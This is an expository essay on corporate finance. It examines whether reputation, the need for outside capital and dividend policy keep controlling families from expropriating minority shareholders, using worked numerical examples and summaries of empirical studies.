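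Suppose the cement company has 100 shares. They are worth 2 each if the family is honest, and 1 each if it is dishonest and will take half of the profits from next year on. Investors think the two are equally likely, so they pay 1.5 a share. The family has already sold some shares and plans to sell 50 more next year. A dishonest family could take 20 from the company this year.

If a dishonest family takes the 20, investors learn that it is dishonest, and next year it gets 50 for its 50 shares instead of 75. With a δ of 0.9, this loss of 25 counts as 22.5 today. That is more than 20, so the family leaves the money alone, as an honest family would. If it planned to sell only 30 more shares, the loss would count as 13.5 and it would take the 20.

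The shares the family has yet to sell act as a pledge of good behaviour. If it had sold them all at once, it would have had nothing left to lose, and buyers, knowing this, would have paid less. This helps explain why controllers in Gomes's model sell gradually, and more slowly when they have more to gain from cheating.

In the example, investors learn nothing from a year without theft, because both kinds of family behave well. They would learn something if dishonest families sometimes stole. Suppose investors initially put the chance that the family is honest at 10%, and a dishonest family takes the money half the time. Out of 100 such families, the 10 honest ones leave the money alone, and so do 45 of the 90 dishonest ones. After a year without theft, investors therefore put the chance of honesty at 10 in 55, or about 18%. Each further year without theft raises it again, which makes the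 reputation more valuable to a dishonest family and gives it more reason to keep behaving honestly.

Gomes concluded that controllers can in effect commit themselves not to expropriate minority investors, even without any formal protection. As a result, share prices are significantly higher and more companies sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more even if they doubt the controller's honesty, because a dishonest controller that behaves well for ten years still leaves them ten years of profits.

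How much more buyers pay for a share depends on how long they expect the family to behave well. Suppose a share pays 10 a year if the family takes nothing and 5 a year if it takes half of the cash flow. With a discount factor of 0.9, the share is worth 90 in the first case and 45 in the second. It is worth about 74 if buyers expect the family to take nothing for ten years and half after that, and about 57 if they expect only three good years.

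### Why the next kiln may not matter

The need to raise money for expansion restrains a controlling family from expropriating minority investors only if the money is hard to get elsewhere. A company that can borrow, for example, may not need its shareholders' goodwill to grow.

Suppose the next kiln would bring the family 5 a year. If the family cheats its shareholders, nobody will buy new shares at a good price, but a bank may still lend the money against the kiln or the land. If the loan costs the family 1 a year more than selling shares, cheating loses it only 1 a year instead of 5. It would then refrain from taking 30 only if δ were at least 0.968, rather than 0.857. If the loan costs no more than the shares, the family loses nothing by cheating. So even if the company needs the kiln, the family may not need a good name with shareholders to build it. The government with its Swiss bank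 account was in the same position, except that it replaced its lenders with its own savings.

A loan also doesn't reduce the family's risk as a sale of shares does. Buyers of the family's shares bear part of the loss if cement prices collapse. If the company borrows instead, the family keeps all of its shares and all of that risk, and the company must repay the bank even in bad years. A family with most of its wealth in one company therefore has a reason to sell shares even when the company needs no money, and that alone can make a good name with investors worth keeping.

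How many shares a controller still hopes to sell may be a better guide to how it will treat minority investors than how fast the company is growing. A family that owns 80% of a company may have a strong reason to treat them well even if it has no plans to expand. That reason may be weak for a family that has sold down to the smallest stake it needs to keep control, or whose wealth is already spread over many businesses, even if it does plan to expand.

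This argument holds only if lenders don't care how the family has treated its shareholders. A bank may think that a family that sold itself the company's land cheaply would also move assets out of the bank's reach. If so, the family could neither sell shares nor borrow, and its need for money would restrain it again, much as Cole and Kehoe's government had to pay the bank to keep its workers. The argument is therefore strongest where lenders have good security and courts that let them seize it, and shareholders have neither. Only data can show whether companies that need outside money treat minority investors better.

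Reputation may also be hard to distinguish from investors' optimism. Shleifer and Vishny discuss pyramid schemes, whose promoters pay early investors with money from later ones and so appear to be earning high returns. Millions of Russians subscribed to one called MMM, which spent part of the proceeds on television advertising. Like a dishonest controller, the promoter of such a scheme pays reliably at first because a good record brings in more money. Shleifer and Vishny don't believe that investors generally pay for worthless shares, but they cite evidence that investors tend to overvalue the shares of companies that are issuing them. A high price for minority shares in a country with weak legal protection could therefore mean that the controller has earned a good reputation, that the controller is faking one, or that investors are too optimistic.

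### What investors have to see

All the models in which reputation protects investors assume that the relationship lasts long enough for investors to respond, and that the controller has no good substitute for what they can withhold. They also assume that investors can see what the controller does, but an outsider may never learn that a company sold its land too cheaply.

Suppose investors have only a 50% chance of discovering that the controller has taken the 30. The controller then expects to lose 2.5 a year from reduced future access instead of 5, and needs a δ of at least 0.923 to hold back. If the chance of discovery is 20%, it needs a δ of at least 0.968. Investors may also punish an honest controller by mistake, since low profits can result from theft or from a bad year for cement. If the controller expects investors to blame it for every bad year, its good name is worth less, so it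 has less reason to protect it.

More openness doesn't always help, however. *Firm reputation and agency* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2025) studies a firm's reputation with its customers, who can't tell whether it would always make good products or would cut corners if it could. The owner can pay the manager in a way that makes cutting corners unattractive, but this is expensive, and a firm that would never cut corners doesn't need it. If customers can see the manager's contract, they may take this kind of pay as a sign that the firm isn't trustworthy. An owner who knows which kind of firm it is then avoids such contracts, and in the model a firm with a long enough future cannot keep its good name. If customers can't see the contract, a long future helps the firm's reputation.

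The effect disappears when the owner is an outside institution that knows no more about the firm than its customers do, because customers can't infer from its choice of contract whether the firm is trustworthy. The model is about customers, so it is only suggestive about shareholders. But controlling families usually know far more about their companies than outsiders do, and if a family suddenly adopts strict rules against deals with its own firms, investors may wonder why it needs them.

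## Do investors punish those who have cheated them?

In the simple choice above, a controller who takes 30 gives up 5 a year because investors never finance the controller again. Researchers have mostly studied share prices to find out whether real investors behave like this.

A company's shares usually fall when news breaks that it has cheated someone. Researchers subtract the movement of the whole stock market on the same day and call the rest the abnormal return. Only part of this fall comes from lost reputation. Suppose a company claims to have assets of 120 but has only 100, and investors pay 1 for each 1 of assets. When the truth comes out, its market value drops from 120 to 70. Of the 50 lost, 20 corrects the false accounts, and another 5 is what investors expect the company to pay in fines and damages. The remaining 25 is the *reputational loss*, which represents the sales the company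 will lose and the extra it will pay for money and supplies because people trust it less. Researchers calculate the 25 by subtraction, so any error in the other numbers also affects it.

### American companies with false accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, used this method on all 585 cases of financial misreporting that American federal authorities opened from 1978 to 2002. A case usually begins with bad news, such as an auditor's departure or the company's admission of an irregularity. An investigation, charges and a settlement may follow, and the process took more than four years on average. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns only for the days when news of a case came out.

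The first piece of bad news cut the share price by an average of 25% in one day. Over all the news days, the 384 companies with sufficient data lost 38% on average and $152.5 billion in total. To estimate how much of this loss came from correcting the false accounts, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each company's largest write-off of assets during the case by the usual ratio of market to book value in its industry.

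| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements of investors' lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of false accounts | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputational loss (the remainder) | 101.5 | 66.6% |

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, its shareholders lost that dollar, another 36 cents from legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to the company's reputation. The average loss was $397 million but the median was $21 million, because a few very large companies dominate the totals.

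The remainder includes more than lost trust. Karpoff and colleagues also count the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, which a company would face even if everybody still trusted it. The news may also reveal that the business is doing badly, since companies in trouble have more reason to falsify their accounts, and about a third of the companies in the sample went bankrupt. When Karpoff and colleagues looked only at the 194 companies that survived, the reputational share was even larger, at 73%. The reputational loss would disappear only if the correction of the accounts were about 3.7 times their estimate. That seems too much for the whole sample, but perhaps not for a company whose false accounts showed rapid growth, since investors may have been paying for the growth and not for the assets.

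If reputational losses come from investors refusing to provide more money, they should be largest at companies that depend most on outside capital. The evidence is mixed. Companies with more debt lost more, as expected if lenders become more cautious. But so did companies that generated more cash, which need less outside capital. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that strong cash flow may simply indicate a valuable reputation. Losses were also larger at companies that did research, whose business partners often have to rely on promises that are hard to write into a contract. Customers and suppliers may therefore do much of the punishing.

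### Customers, investors and strangers

When American cases run long, it is hard to tell which news moved the share price on a given day. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange at that time usually said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors hardly ever sued afterwards.

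Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies, then those where news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or something else might have moved the price, which left 40. They measured the abnormal return over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after, and subtracted fines and compensation.

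| | Victims were customers or investors | Victims were third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of company value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

Across all 40 cases the reputational loss was 1.41% of the company's value, about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together. But all of it came from cases where the victims dealt with the company, such as customers who had bought unsuitable mortgage policies or shareholders in a company that was late in disclosing important news. The share price did not fall when a bank had neglected its checks against money laundering or failed to report its trades in other companies' shares. Fines alone were somewhat higher in these cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

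Armour and colleagues also considered whether investors were reacting only to the end of a profitable abuse. If so, the loss in share value should have been larger where the misconduct clearly brought in money, as mis-selling does, than where it didn't, as with careless handling of customers' data. They found no such difference. The sample had only fourteen third-party cases, but the pattern held when they put back 40 of the cases they had excluded. Research on pollution, which mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter, gives a similar result. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, companies caught breaking environmental rules lost 0.62% of their value on average, and the part due to reputation was not statistically different from zero.

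A customer learns much more about how a bank might treat her from news that it sold bad policies than from news that it was lax about money launderers. Reputation therefore protects the people a company expects to deal with again, and it protects others only if those people would take the others' mistreatment as a warning. Armour and colleagues concluded on VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

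Minority investors are only partly protected. Once a family has no more shares to sell, its minority shareholders are in much the same position as the victims of money laundering, unless lenders, customers or suppliers take up their cause. The British evidence is also of little help in judging how investors act on their own, because Armour and colleagues combined different kinds of cases. Only six of the 26 concerned late news to the stock market, while at least twelve concerned the selling or advertising of products to customers.

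### Who bears the loss

A fall in the share price hurts every shareholder, including those the controller has cheated. Suppose the cement family's land sale comes to light. The company is now worth 160, and the family, with its 30% stake, is 28 ahead. If damage to the company's reputation reduces its value by a quarter, close to the American average, it loses another 40. The family bears 12 of this and is still 16 ahead. The minority investors, who lost 28 in the land sale, lose another 28 from its discovery.

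With a 60% stake, the family would have gained only 16 from the sale and would lose 24 afterwards, so it would do better without the sale. At the British figure of 2.31%, the company would lose less than 4, and neither family would lose much. A large reputational loss for the company therefore need not punish the controller heavily. Karpoff and colleagues found in a companion study that American managers who falsify accounts often suffer personally, but nobody can dismiss a family that holds most of the votes.

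The controller also has to weigh the chance of not being caught. Karpoff and colleagues point out that the number of American cases was about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts. That would be the chance of being caught if every restatement meant misconduct and every company that cheated restated its accounts. Alawadhi and colleagues later estimated that the authorities catch and punish only 3.5% of financial misrepresentation. In the earlier choice between taking 30 and keeping access worth 5 a year, the controller would need a discount factor of at least 0.938 to refrain if the chance of being caught were 40%, and at least 0.994 if it were 3.5%.

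### Beyond the United States and Britain

*Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combined 111 studies, covering 17 countries, of how share prices react to news of financial crime by listed companies. The published estimates averaged a fall of 4.8% over the days around the news. Large negative effects are easier to publish than small or unclear ones, and correcting for this reduced the estimated fall to 2.1%. The same correction reduced the estimated fall per day from 1.8% to 0.5%.

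Share prices fell further after accounting fraud than after other financial crimes, and further in common-law countries such as the United States. Karpoff and colleagues studied accounting fraud in the United States, so their 38% probably overstates the loss a controller elsewhere faces. Strong law may partly explain the large American losses, because investors can react only to misconduct they hear about. In these cases, a regulator with the power to demand documents investigated the company and published its findings.

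China is a useful comparison because its courts do much less for investors. Liebman and Milhaupt (2008), in *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market*, studied companies that the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges publicly criticised between 2001 and 2006. On average, these companies' shares trailed the Shanghai market by up to 6% in the weeks after they disclosed the misconduct, and by up to 3% more after the exchange criticised them. But *The Effects of Reputational Sanctions on Culpable Firms* (2023) reports that public criticism was a weak, if not ineffective, deterrent to further misconduct by Chinese companies.

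### What exposed companies pay for capital

The terms of a company's next loan show the cost of a bad reputation more directly than its share price, which reflects what investors expect to happen. *State Ownership and Bank Loan Contracting*, a study of Chinese lending, cites a 2008 finding by Graham, Li and Qiu that debt became more expensive for companies after their fraud came to light. A family that cheats its shareholders may therefore not escape its reputation by borrowing instead of selling shares. An article on LexBlog argues that lending arrangements may help explain why controllers don't take more where shareholders have little protection. Selling shares is expensive in such places, so companies turn to banks, which can impose discipline that shareholders cannot.

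Some evidence from China supports this. People whom Liebman and Milhaupt interviewed indicated that banks and bank regulators used the exchanges' criticisms. *Institutions and Corporate Reputation* finds that when Chinese companies with publicly traded bonds became involved in lawsuits, their bonds lost value and their borrowing terms became stricter. Both effects were larger in provinces with weak legal protection, which suggests that lenders rely more on a company's reputation where they can rely less on the courts. The comparison across countries suggested the opposite, but countries differ in many ways besides their laws, while the provinces share one national government and one bond market. However, lenders may also see a lawsuit as a sign that a company is short of money, and more than a third of the wider set of lawsuits concerned loans. The stricter terms could therefore reflect fear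 of default as much as lost trust.

Investors seem to punish milder forms of exposure less. When the Shanghai exchange sent companies letters questioning their annual reports, the companies' share prices fell and they were more likely to amend the reports. However, *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws in Weak Institutional Environments* found no evidence that they paid more for capital afterwards. Such a letter doesn't prove theft, so lenders may have had little reason to think worse of the companies.

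Punishing one company can also restrain others. A loan guarantee commits a company to repay somebody else's debt, so a controller can use one to make minority investors carry the risk of the controller's own borrowing. D'Acunto and Xie (2022) found that after some Chinese state-owned companies were caught giving fraudulent guarantees, others in the same place or industry cut their guarantees by more than state-owned companies elsewhere did. The reaction was stronger where the chief executive had more to fear for his or her career. These managers seem to have responded mainly to the threat to their jobs, which a family that controls its own company does not face.

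## Do firms that need outside money treat minority investors better?

If controllers expect investors to punish expropriation, those who need outside capital should treat minority investors better than those who can fund their firms without it. Economists began testing this in the early 2000s, after a brokerage and a credit-rating agency published scores of how well hundreds of companies treated or informed their shareholders.

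### Good projects and the temptation to take

Durnev and Kim (2004), in *To Steal or Not to Steal*, model a controller who decides at the same time how much of the company's money to invest and how much to take. The company has many possible projects, and each earns a little less than the one before. Fines, bribes and other costs use up a fixed fraction of the money taken, and that fraction is larger where investor protection is stronger.

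Suppose the cement family owns 60% of the company and loses 28 of every 100 it takes, so it keeps 72. If the company instead invests the 100 and gets back 120, the family's share is also 72. The family therefore lets the company invest in every project that returns more than 120 per 100, and takes the rest of the money.

Suppose one company's best project returns 150 for every 100 invested, and the company can invest 50 before returns fall to 100. Another company's best project returns 180, and that company can invest 80 before returns fall to 100. Durnev and Kim assume that a company with more good projects also has more money, so in this example each has 20 more than it can profitably invest. In the weak-law case below, the family loses only 10 of every 100 it takes.

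| | Few good projects, 70 to spend | Many good projects, 100 to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law | Family takes 40 (57%) | Family takes 40 (40%) |
| Weak law | Family takes 70 (100%) | Family takes 70 (70%) |

Durnev and Kim define the quality of governance as the fraction of the company's value that the controller does not take. By this definition, good projects improve governance by 30 points where the law is weak and 17 points where it is strong.

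However, the family takes the same amount from both companies, and the fraction falls only because the second company has more money. If both had 100 to spend, the family would take 30 less from the company with many good projects, whether the law was strong or weak. The prediction that good projects matter more under weak law therefore depends on the assumption that companies with better projects also have more money.

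The need for outside capital also restrains the controller. Suppose a family must pay for a new kiln entirely by selling shares in it. Investors value the whole project at 200, and the family can sell at most 60% without losing control, so it can raise at most 120. If the kiln costs 60, the family can pocket the other 60, but if it costs 90, the family can pocket only 30. This restraint does not depend on reputation, since the family sells shares only once. Durnev and Kim also conjectured, without deriving it, that the need for capital matters more under weak law, where investors are most distrustful.

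### Scores for 859 companies

The brokerage CLSA asked its financial analysts 57 yes-or-no questions about each of 494 large companies in 24 countries, mostly emerging markets. The questions covered topics such as board independence and the protection of minority shareholders. South Africa's 40 companies averaged 61 out of 100, while the only Russian company scored 14. Standard & Poor's (S&P) counted how many of 91 items, such as details of ownership and accounting policies, each of 573 companies disclosed. Both organisations rated 208 of the companies, so the two sets together cover 859 companies in 27 countries.

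Durnev and Kim measured a company's investment opportunities by its sales growth from 1998 to 2000. They measured its need for outside capital as the growth rate of its assets minus the rate at which they could have grown on retained profits and a constant ratio of debt to assets. A company that earns 10% a year on its shareholders' money can grow by about 11% this way. If its assets grew by 20%, its need for outside capital was about 9 percentage points.

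Companies with faster growth or a greater need for capital had better ratings. Durnev and Kim report that companies whose growth was one standard deviation higher scored 4.9 points higher on the CLSA rating, which averaged 49. Those whose need for capital was one standard deviation greater scored 2.1 points higher. These estimates cover only the 344 non-financial companies with enough data, and they vary with each country's law. Durnev and Kim scored the law by multiplying a score for shareholder rights by one for the rule of law, which gave results from 3 in Mexico to 42 in Hong Kong and Chile. Their estimates imply the following changes in a company's rating.

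| | Score for the law | 10 points faster sales growth | 10 points more need for outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| South Korea | 13 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Malaysia | 21 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Hong Kong | 42 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

In countries whose law scores above about 27, faster growth is associated with a worse rating. These include India, Singapore, Hong Kong and Chile, which together supply about a third of the companies CLSA rated. A greater need for capital is associated with a better rating everywhere, but the effect is small compared with the average gap of 38 points between the best and worst CLSA ratings within a country. The evidence that the need for capital matters more under weak law is also mixed. The difference was statistically significant for the part of the rating that concerns the protection of minority shareholders, but not for the rating as a whole.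 Gomes argued that a need to grow does not by itself build a reputation, and effects this small give little reason to disagree.

The controller's share of the profits was associated with a much larger difference. Companies where this share was one standard deviation higher scored 12.7 points higher on protection of minority shareholders, for which the average score was 60. Companies scored 8.6 points lower when the controller's share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits by at least 10 percentage points. Durnev and Kim had ownership data for only 173 of the companies CLSA rated, and the data were from 1996.

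They also found that investors paid more for companies with better ratings. A CLSA rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a Tobin's q about 9% higher on average, 13% in Mexico and 5% in Hong Kong. A controller who plans to sell shares may therefore gain most from a good rating in countries where few companies have one.

Klapper and Love (2002), in *Corporate Governance, Investor Protection, and Performance in Emerging Markets*, studied 374 companies in 14 countries and also found that companies with faster sales growth had better ratings. Ratings mattered more for a company's value and profits where the law was weak. But companies in those countries had worse ratings on average, so Klapper and Love concluded that companies can only partly make up for bad law. They used the CLSA ratings too, so their results do not independently confirm Durnev and Kim's.

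Klapper and Love also found lower ratings at companies with more buildings and machinery relative to sales. They suggest that such assets are easier to watch and harder to steal than research or inventories, so shareholders need fewer safeguards. A cement company might therefore have a worse rating than a software company even if their controlling owners are equally honest.

### Why a company in a poor country might not bother

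In *Why Do Countries Matter so Much for Corporate Governance?*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004) argue that where capital is scarce, a company's own circumstances explain very little about how well it is governed. Good governance takes money and management time, because a respected auditor charges more and independent directors expect proper pay. The main reward is cheaper outside capital, which is worth little to a company that can raise only a little of it.

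Suppose a better auditor and board cost a company 3 a year, and investors then accept a return two percentage points lower. A company that raises 300 saves 6 a year in returns to investors and comes out 3 ahead. A company in a country with poorly developed financial markets may be able to raise only 100, so it would save 2 and lose 1. It has no financial reason to improve its governance, even if its projects are as good and it needs the money just as badly.

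Companies that already have minority investors face another obstacle. In the land sale described at the beginning, the family with a 30% stake gained 28 at the minority investors' expense. If the family now makes a binding promise never to do such a deal, it gives up that 28 to people who have already bought their shares. The promise is worthwhile for the family only if a new kiln brings it more than 28. A founder who still owns the whole company does not have this problem, because new buyers pay a higher share price for the promise. Doidge and colleagues note that this transfer makes existing companies slower to improve their governance when their opportunities improve. Aggarwal, Erel and colleagues compared American and foreign companies and found that minority shareholders benefit from better governance, partly at the controllers' expense.

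To test their argument, Doidge and colleagues used the CLSA ratings, a larger set of S&P scores, and ratings of companies in 22 rich countries by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors. They left out banks and other financial companies. They then calculated how much of the variation in ratings a company's country alone explained, and how much its sales growth, size, cash, ownership and need for outside finance explained.

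| Rating | Companies | Explained by country | Explained by company traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLSA | 376 | 39% | 4% |
| S&P | 711 | 73% | 22% |
| ISS | 1,449 | 72% | About 4% |

Much of what company traits seem to explain comes from differences between countries. Country alone explained 73% of the variation in S&P scores, and adding company traits raised this only to 75%. Among poorer countries, company traits alone explained 2% of the variation, and adding them to country explained nothing more. Among richer countries, company traits alone explained 16%, and adding them to country raised the explained share from 52% to 60%. This fits the argument that company circumstances matter only where capital is available.

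The theory also implies that companies in poor countries should have similarly bad ratings, because good governance is rarely worthwhile there. Doidge and colleagues instead found substantial variation. Country and the company traits they measured explained only about half of it. Some controllers in poor countries evidently adopt better practices for reasons that sales growth and size don't capture.

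### Comparing the two results

The researchers disagree partly because they asked different questions. Durnev and Kim asked whether companies that need capital have better ratings on average, while Doidge and colleagues asked how much of the difference in ratings between companies the need for capital explains. A small but real effect would mean that companies needing capital have better ratings on average, even though that need explains very little of the difference between companies.

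The studies also handled variation between countries differently. If companies in faster-growing countries tend to have better ratings, comparing all companies at once will show a link between growth and ratings, even if growth makes no difference within any country. Durnev and Kim used a method that lets some differences between countries count towards the result. Doidge and colleagues reported that this method's assumptions failed a standard test when applied to the ratings. When they compared companies within countries, sales growth no longer had a statistically significant link with the CLSA ratings.

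However, Durnev and Kim's own estimates suggest that growth goes with better ratings in Mexico and worse ones in Hong Kong. The average across all countries could therefore be close to zero even if growth mattered in some of them. Doidge and colleagues did not allow for this in their main estimates. When they divided the S&P companies by the strength of the law, company traits explained more where the law was strong, the reverse of Durnev and Kim's result.

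This suggests that good corporate governance may build on good law instead of replacing it. A promise to publish audited accounts, for example, is worth more in a country with competent auditors and courts. Durnev and Kim's finding that investors pay more for good ratings where the law is weak is consistent with this, since investors can value good governance highly even where few companies can afford to provide it.

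### What a rating can miss

None of these ratings measures theft. A company can disclose all 91 of S&P's items and still sell its land cheaply to the controller's private firm. CLSA's questions about minority shareholders come closer, but about 30% of its overall rating depends on analysts' opinions. The two ratings were only weakly correlated (0.20) among the 208 companies that both organisations rated.

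The same rules may also mean different things in different countries. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Which Aspects of Corporate Governance Matter in Emerging Markets* describes research on Brazil, India, Korea and Turkey, in which an index with the same items for all four countries had no predictive value. The researchers had built better indices for each country separately, largely by hand. The post adds that much of what matters in governance may be invisible to researchers and even to a company's own outside investors.

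CLSA and S&P also did not choose companies at random. CLSA picked large companies that interested investors. Doidge and colleagues compared the rated companies with almost 15,000 others and found that all three organisations were more likely to rate large companies and those in industries that need more outside finance. CLSA also favoured companies with fast-growing sales. The ratings therefore cover few of the companies that investors had already given up on, perhaps because their controllers took too much. Durnev and Kim adjusted for the choice of larger companies and got almost the same results, but adjusting for size cannot make up for the missing companies.

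Analysts may also think well of a company because it is successful. To guard against this, Durnev and Kim repeated their tests with S&P's counts, which involve no opinions, and got broadly similar results. They also found no sign that faster-growing companies scored better on CLSA's questions about social responsibility, as they might have if analysts simply liked growing companies. CLSA does not seem to have been trying to please the companies either, since a Hong Kong newspaper reported that it had lost business with those it rated worst.

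### Does growth bring good governance, or the reverse?

Good governance may let a company raise money cheaply and therefore grow faster. So if a study finds good governance at fast-growing companies, we can't conclude that the need for money made their controllers behave well. Economists call this problem reverse causation.

Durnev and Kim measured growth from 1998 to 2000 and used governance ratings for 2000, but this doesn't show that the growth came first, because governance changes slowly. A family might have adopted strict rules in 1995, sold shares on good terms in 1997 and used the money to grow over the next three years. Its high rating in 2000 would then reflect rules that came before the growth. The measure of need for outside capital has the same weakness, since it depends on how fast the company's assets actually grew. A company that nobody would finance could not have grown quickly,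 so it would appear to need little outside capital even if it needed a lot.

Durnev and Kim also tried a statistical method that allows governance and company value to affect each other. The method requires factors that affect one but not the other, so they assumed, for example, that a company's industry affects its value but not its governance. They advised caution and wrote that a full answer would need ratings of the same companies over time. Klapper and Love, whose ratings also come from a single year, likewise left the question open.

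Doidge and colleagues measured each industry's need for outside money as the share of American companies' investment between 1995 and 2000 that cash from their operations did not cover. If a typical American cement maker spent 100 on plant and its business generated 70, they assigned a need of 0.3 to every cement company in the world. Because the figure comes from American companies, a Thai family's good governance of its own cement company cannot have caused it. Industries still differ in other ways, such as how easily a controller can steal their assets.

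Companies in industries that need more outside finance had better S&P scores, even when Doidge and colleagues compared them only with companies in the same country. An industry's need for finance had no significant link with the CLSA or ISS ratings. In poorer countries, it was linked to better S&P scores only among companies whose shares also traded on an American exchange. Among companies without an American listing, none of the company traits made a significant difference.

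This supports the idea that a need for money improves a controller's conduct only when better conduct gives access to plentiful capital. But even among companies with American listings, considering company traits as well as country explained no more of the variation than it did among the others. American listing rules also require more disclosure, which S&P's scores count. And companies choose whether to list in New York, where a controller who already intends to treat investors well has more reason to list.

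## Do dividends work as a promise not to take?

A dividend puts cash in investors' hands, whereas a governance rating describes a company's rules. Once the cement company has paid a dividend, the family can no longer divert that money, and the schoolteacher gets as much per share as the family does.

Suppose the company has 40 in spare cash. If it pays this out, the family gets 12 through its 30% stake and the minority investors get 28. If the family diverts the money instead, and lawyers and shell companies use up 10 as before, it gets 30 and the minority investors get nothing. Paying the dividend therefore costs the family 18. The cost would be 26 for a family with a 10% stake and 6 for one with a 60% stake, so controllers with small cash-flow stakes give up the most by paying dividends.

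As with the land sale, the family would like to promise restraint while it is selling shares, but would rather have the 30 once it has sold them. Paying the dividend prevents the family from diverting that 40, but not the money that stays in the company or next year's profits.

### Sending the company back to investors

Dividends may also partly protect the money that stays in the company. Bajaj, Vijh and Westerfield (2002) describe Michael Rozeff's 1982 argument that a company that pays dividends has to rely more on outside finance, so it faces more scrutiny from the people who provide it. If the cement company has 100 in cash and needs 140 for a kiln, it can keep the cash and raise only 40. If it pays out the 100, it has to raise the full 140, and investors will probably ask what happened to the land.

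Paying dividends also weakens one of the arguments against relying on reputation. The government in Cole and Kehoe's example could default because it could draw on savings in a Swiss bank instead of borrowing again. A company that regularly pays out its spare cash has no such savings, so its controller has more to fear from angry investors.

Paying out cash and then raising it again is expensive, partly because of tax. Norway raised its tax on dividends paid to individuals from 0% to 28%. *Dividends and Taxes* (Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu, 2017) reports that the average payout ratio, the percentage of profits that a company pays as dividends, then fell by 30 percentage points where majority and minority shareholders had little potential for conflict, but by only 18 points where they had more.

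Companies did not choose the tax, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies in a single year. It suggests that some owners will accept a large tax bill to keep paying dividends where shareholders might otherwise come into conflict. But it doesn't show whether controlling owners offered the dividends to keep investors' trust or minority investors insisted on them.

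### Two accounts of why companies pay

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000), in *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World*, set out these two possibilities as rival models. In the *outcome* model, companies pay dividends because legal rights allow minority investors to press insiders effectively for cash, so dividends should be higher where investor protection is stronger. In the *substitute* model, insiders pay dividends to build a reputation for treating minority investors decently, because they hope to sell shares later. They need this reputation less where the law already protects investors, so dividends should be lower there. Dividends from Yukos, a Russian oil company operating under weak courts, could be an example of the substitute model.

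The models also differ on fast-growing companies. In the outcome model, investors with strong rights let such companies keep their cash for new projects, because they expect to share in larger profits later. Investors with weak rights take whatever dividends they can get, whether or not the company has good projects. In the substitute model, a fast-growing company in a country with weak legal protection needs its cash more, but it will also have to sell shares sooner, so a good reputation is worth more to it. It might therefore pay even higher dividends than a slow-growing company.

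| | Outcome model | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends under strong law, compared with weak law | Higher | Lower |
| Effect of fast growth under strong law | Lower dividends | Lower dividends |
| Effect of fast growth under weak law | Little or none | Unclear, possibly higher dividends |

La Porta and colleagues tested the models on about 4,000 companies in 33 countries. Companies paid higher dividends where minority shareholders had stronger rights. In those countries, fast-growing companies paid less than slow-growing ones, while poorly protected shareholders seemed to take whatever dividends they could get, regardless of growth. They concluded that this evidence supported the outcome model.

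Dividends are lower on average in countries with weak legal protection for investors, which counts against the idea that controllers commonly use them to make up for weak law. If they did, dividends in those countries should be at least as high as elsewhere. Some controllers may still do so, since a low national average can include a few companies that pay high dividends to attract investors.

*A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends* (Fidrmuc and Jacob, 2008) compared 6,982 companies in 41 countries and found that culture explained dividends better than legal origin did. Companies paid higher dividends in countries where people value individualism, are less willing to accept unequal power and are more comfortable with uncertainty. Strong shareholder rights and high dividends might both reflect a culture in which people expect to challenge those in charge.

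Dividends also depend on creditors, because cash paid out to shareholders is beyond the reach of creditors as well as the controller. Byrne and O'Connor studied 22,374 companies in 35 countries and found that creditors' legal rights affected dividends more than shareholders' rights did. Where creditors had weak rights, they demanded lower dividends and companies agreed. The outcome model worked best where creditors had strong rights. Low dividends in a country with weak courts may therefore partly reflect pressure from lenders, and not only controllers who want to keep the cash for themselves.

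### What investors demand from business groups

If investors can press for dividends, they should press hardest where they trust the controller least. In a pyramid, they can judge how far to trust the controller by dividing its cash-flow stake by its control rights. The cement family has about 30% of the profits and 55% of the votes, a ratio of 0.55. With one more company in the chain, the ratio would be about 0.3. Without outside pressure, a controller with a low ratio would be expected to pay lower dividends than one with a high ratio.

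*Dividends and Exploration* (Faccio, Lang and Leung, 2000), an early version of a study of Western Europe and East Asia, found the opposite in companies where the controller of a business group held at least 20% of the votes. These companies paid higher dividends than others, and those with a lower ratio paid more. Faccio and colleagues concluded that investors recognised the danger of expropriation and demanded higher dividends. Even without strong legal rights, investors can do this by offering less for shares in companies that pay low dividends.

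The pattern reversed where the controller held only 10% to 20% of the votes. In these loosely affiliated companies, a lower ratio went with lower dividends, which Faccio and colleagues took as a sign that investors had failed to contain expropriation. Investors may have paid less attention because the group's control was harder to see. Such companies made up 2.94% of the European sample but 15.44% of the Asian one. The eleven largest Asian groups controlled nearly 85% of the loosely affiliated companies in their region.

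Faccio, Lang and Young (2001) reported in *Dividends and Expropriation* that companies in business groups paid higher dividends in Europe than in Asia. Family control alone cannot explain the gap, because they found that family control was more pronounced in Western Europe. The presence of other large shareholders was associated with higher dividends in Europe but lower dividends in Asia. These shareholders can stop the controller from taking money, or they can help and share the proceeds. Faccio and colleagues concluded that in Asia they made expropriation worse.

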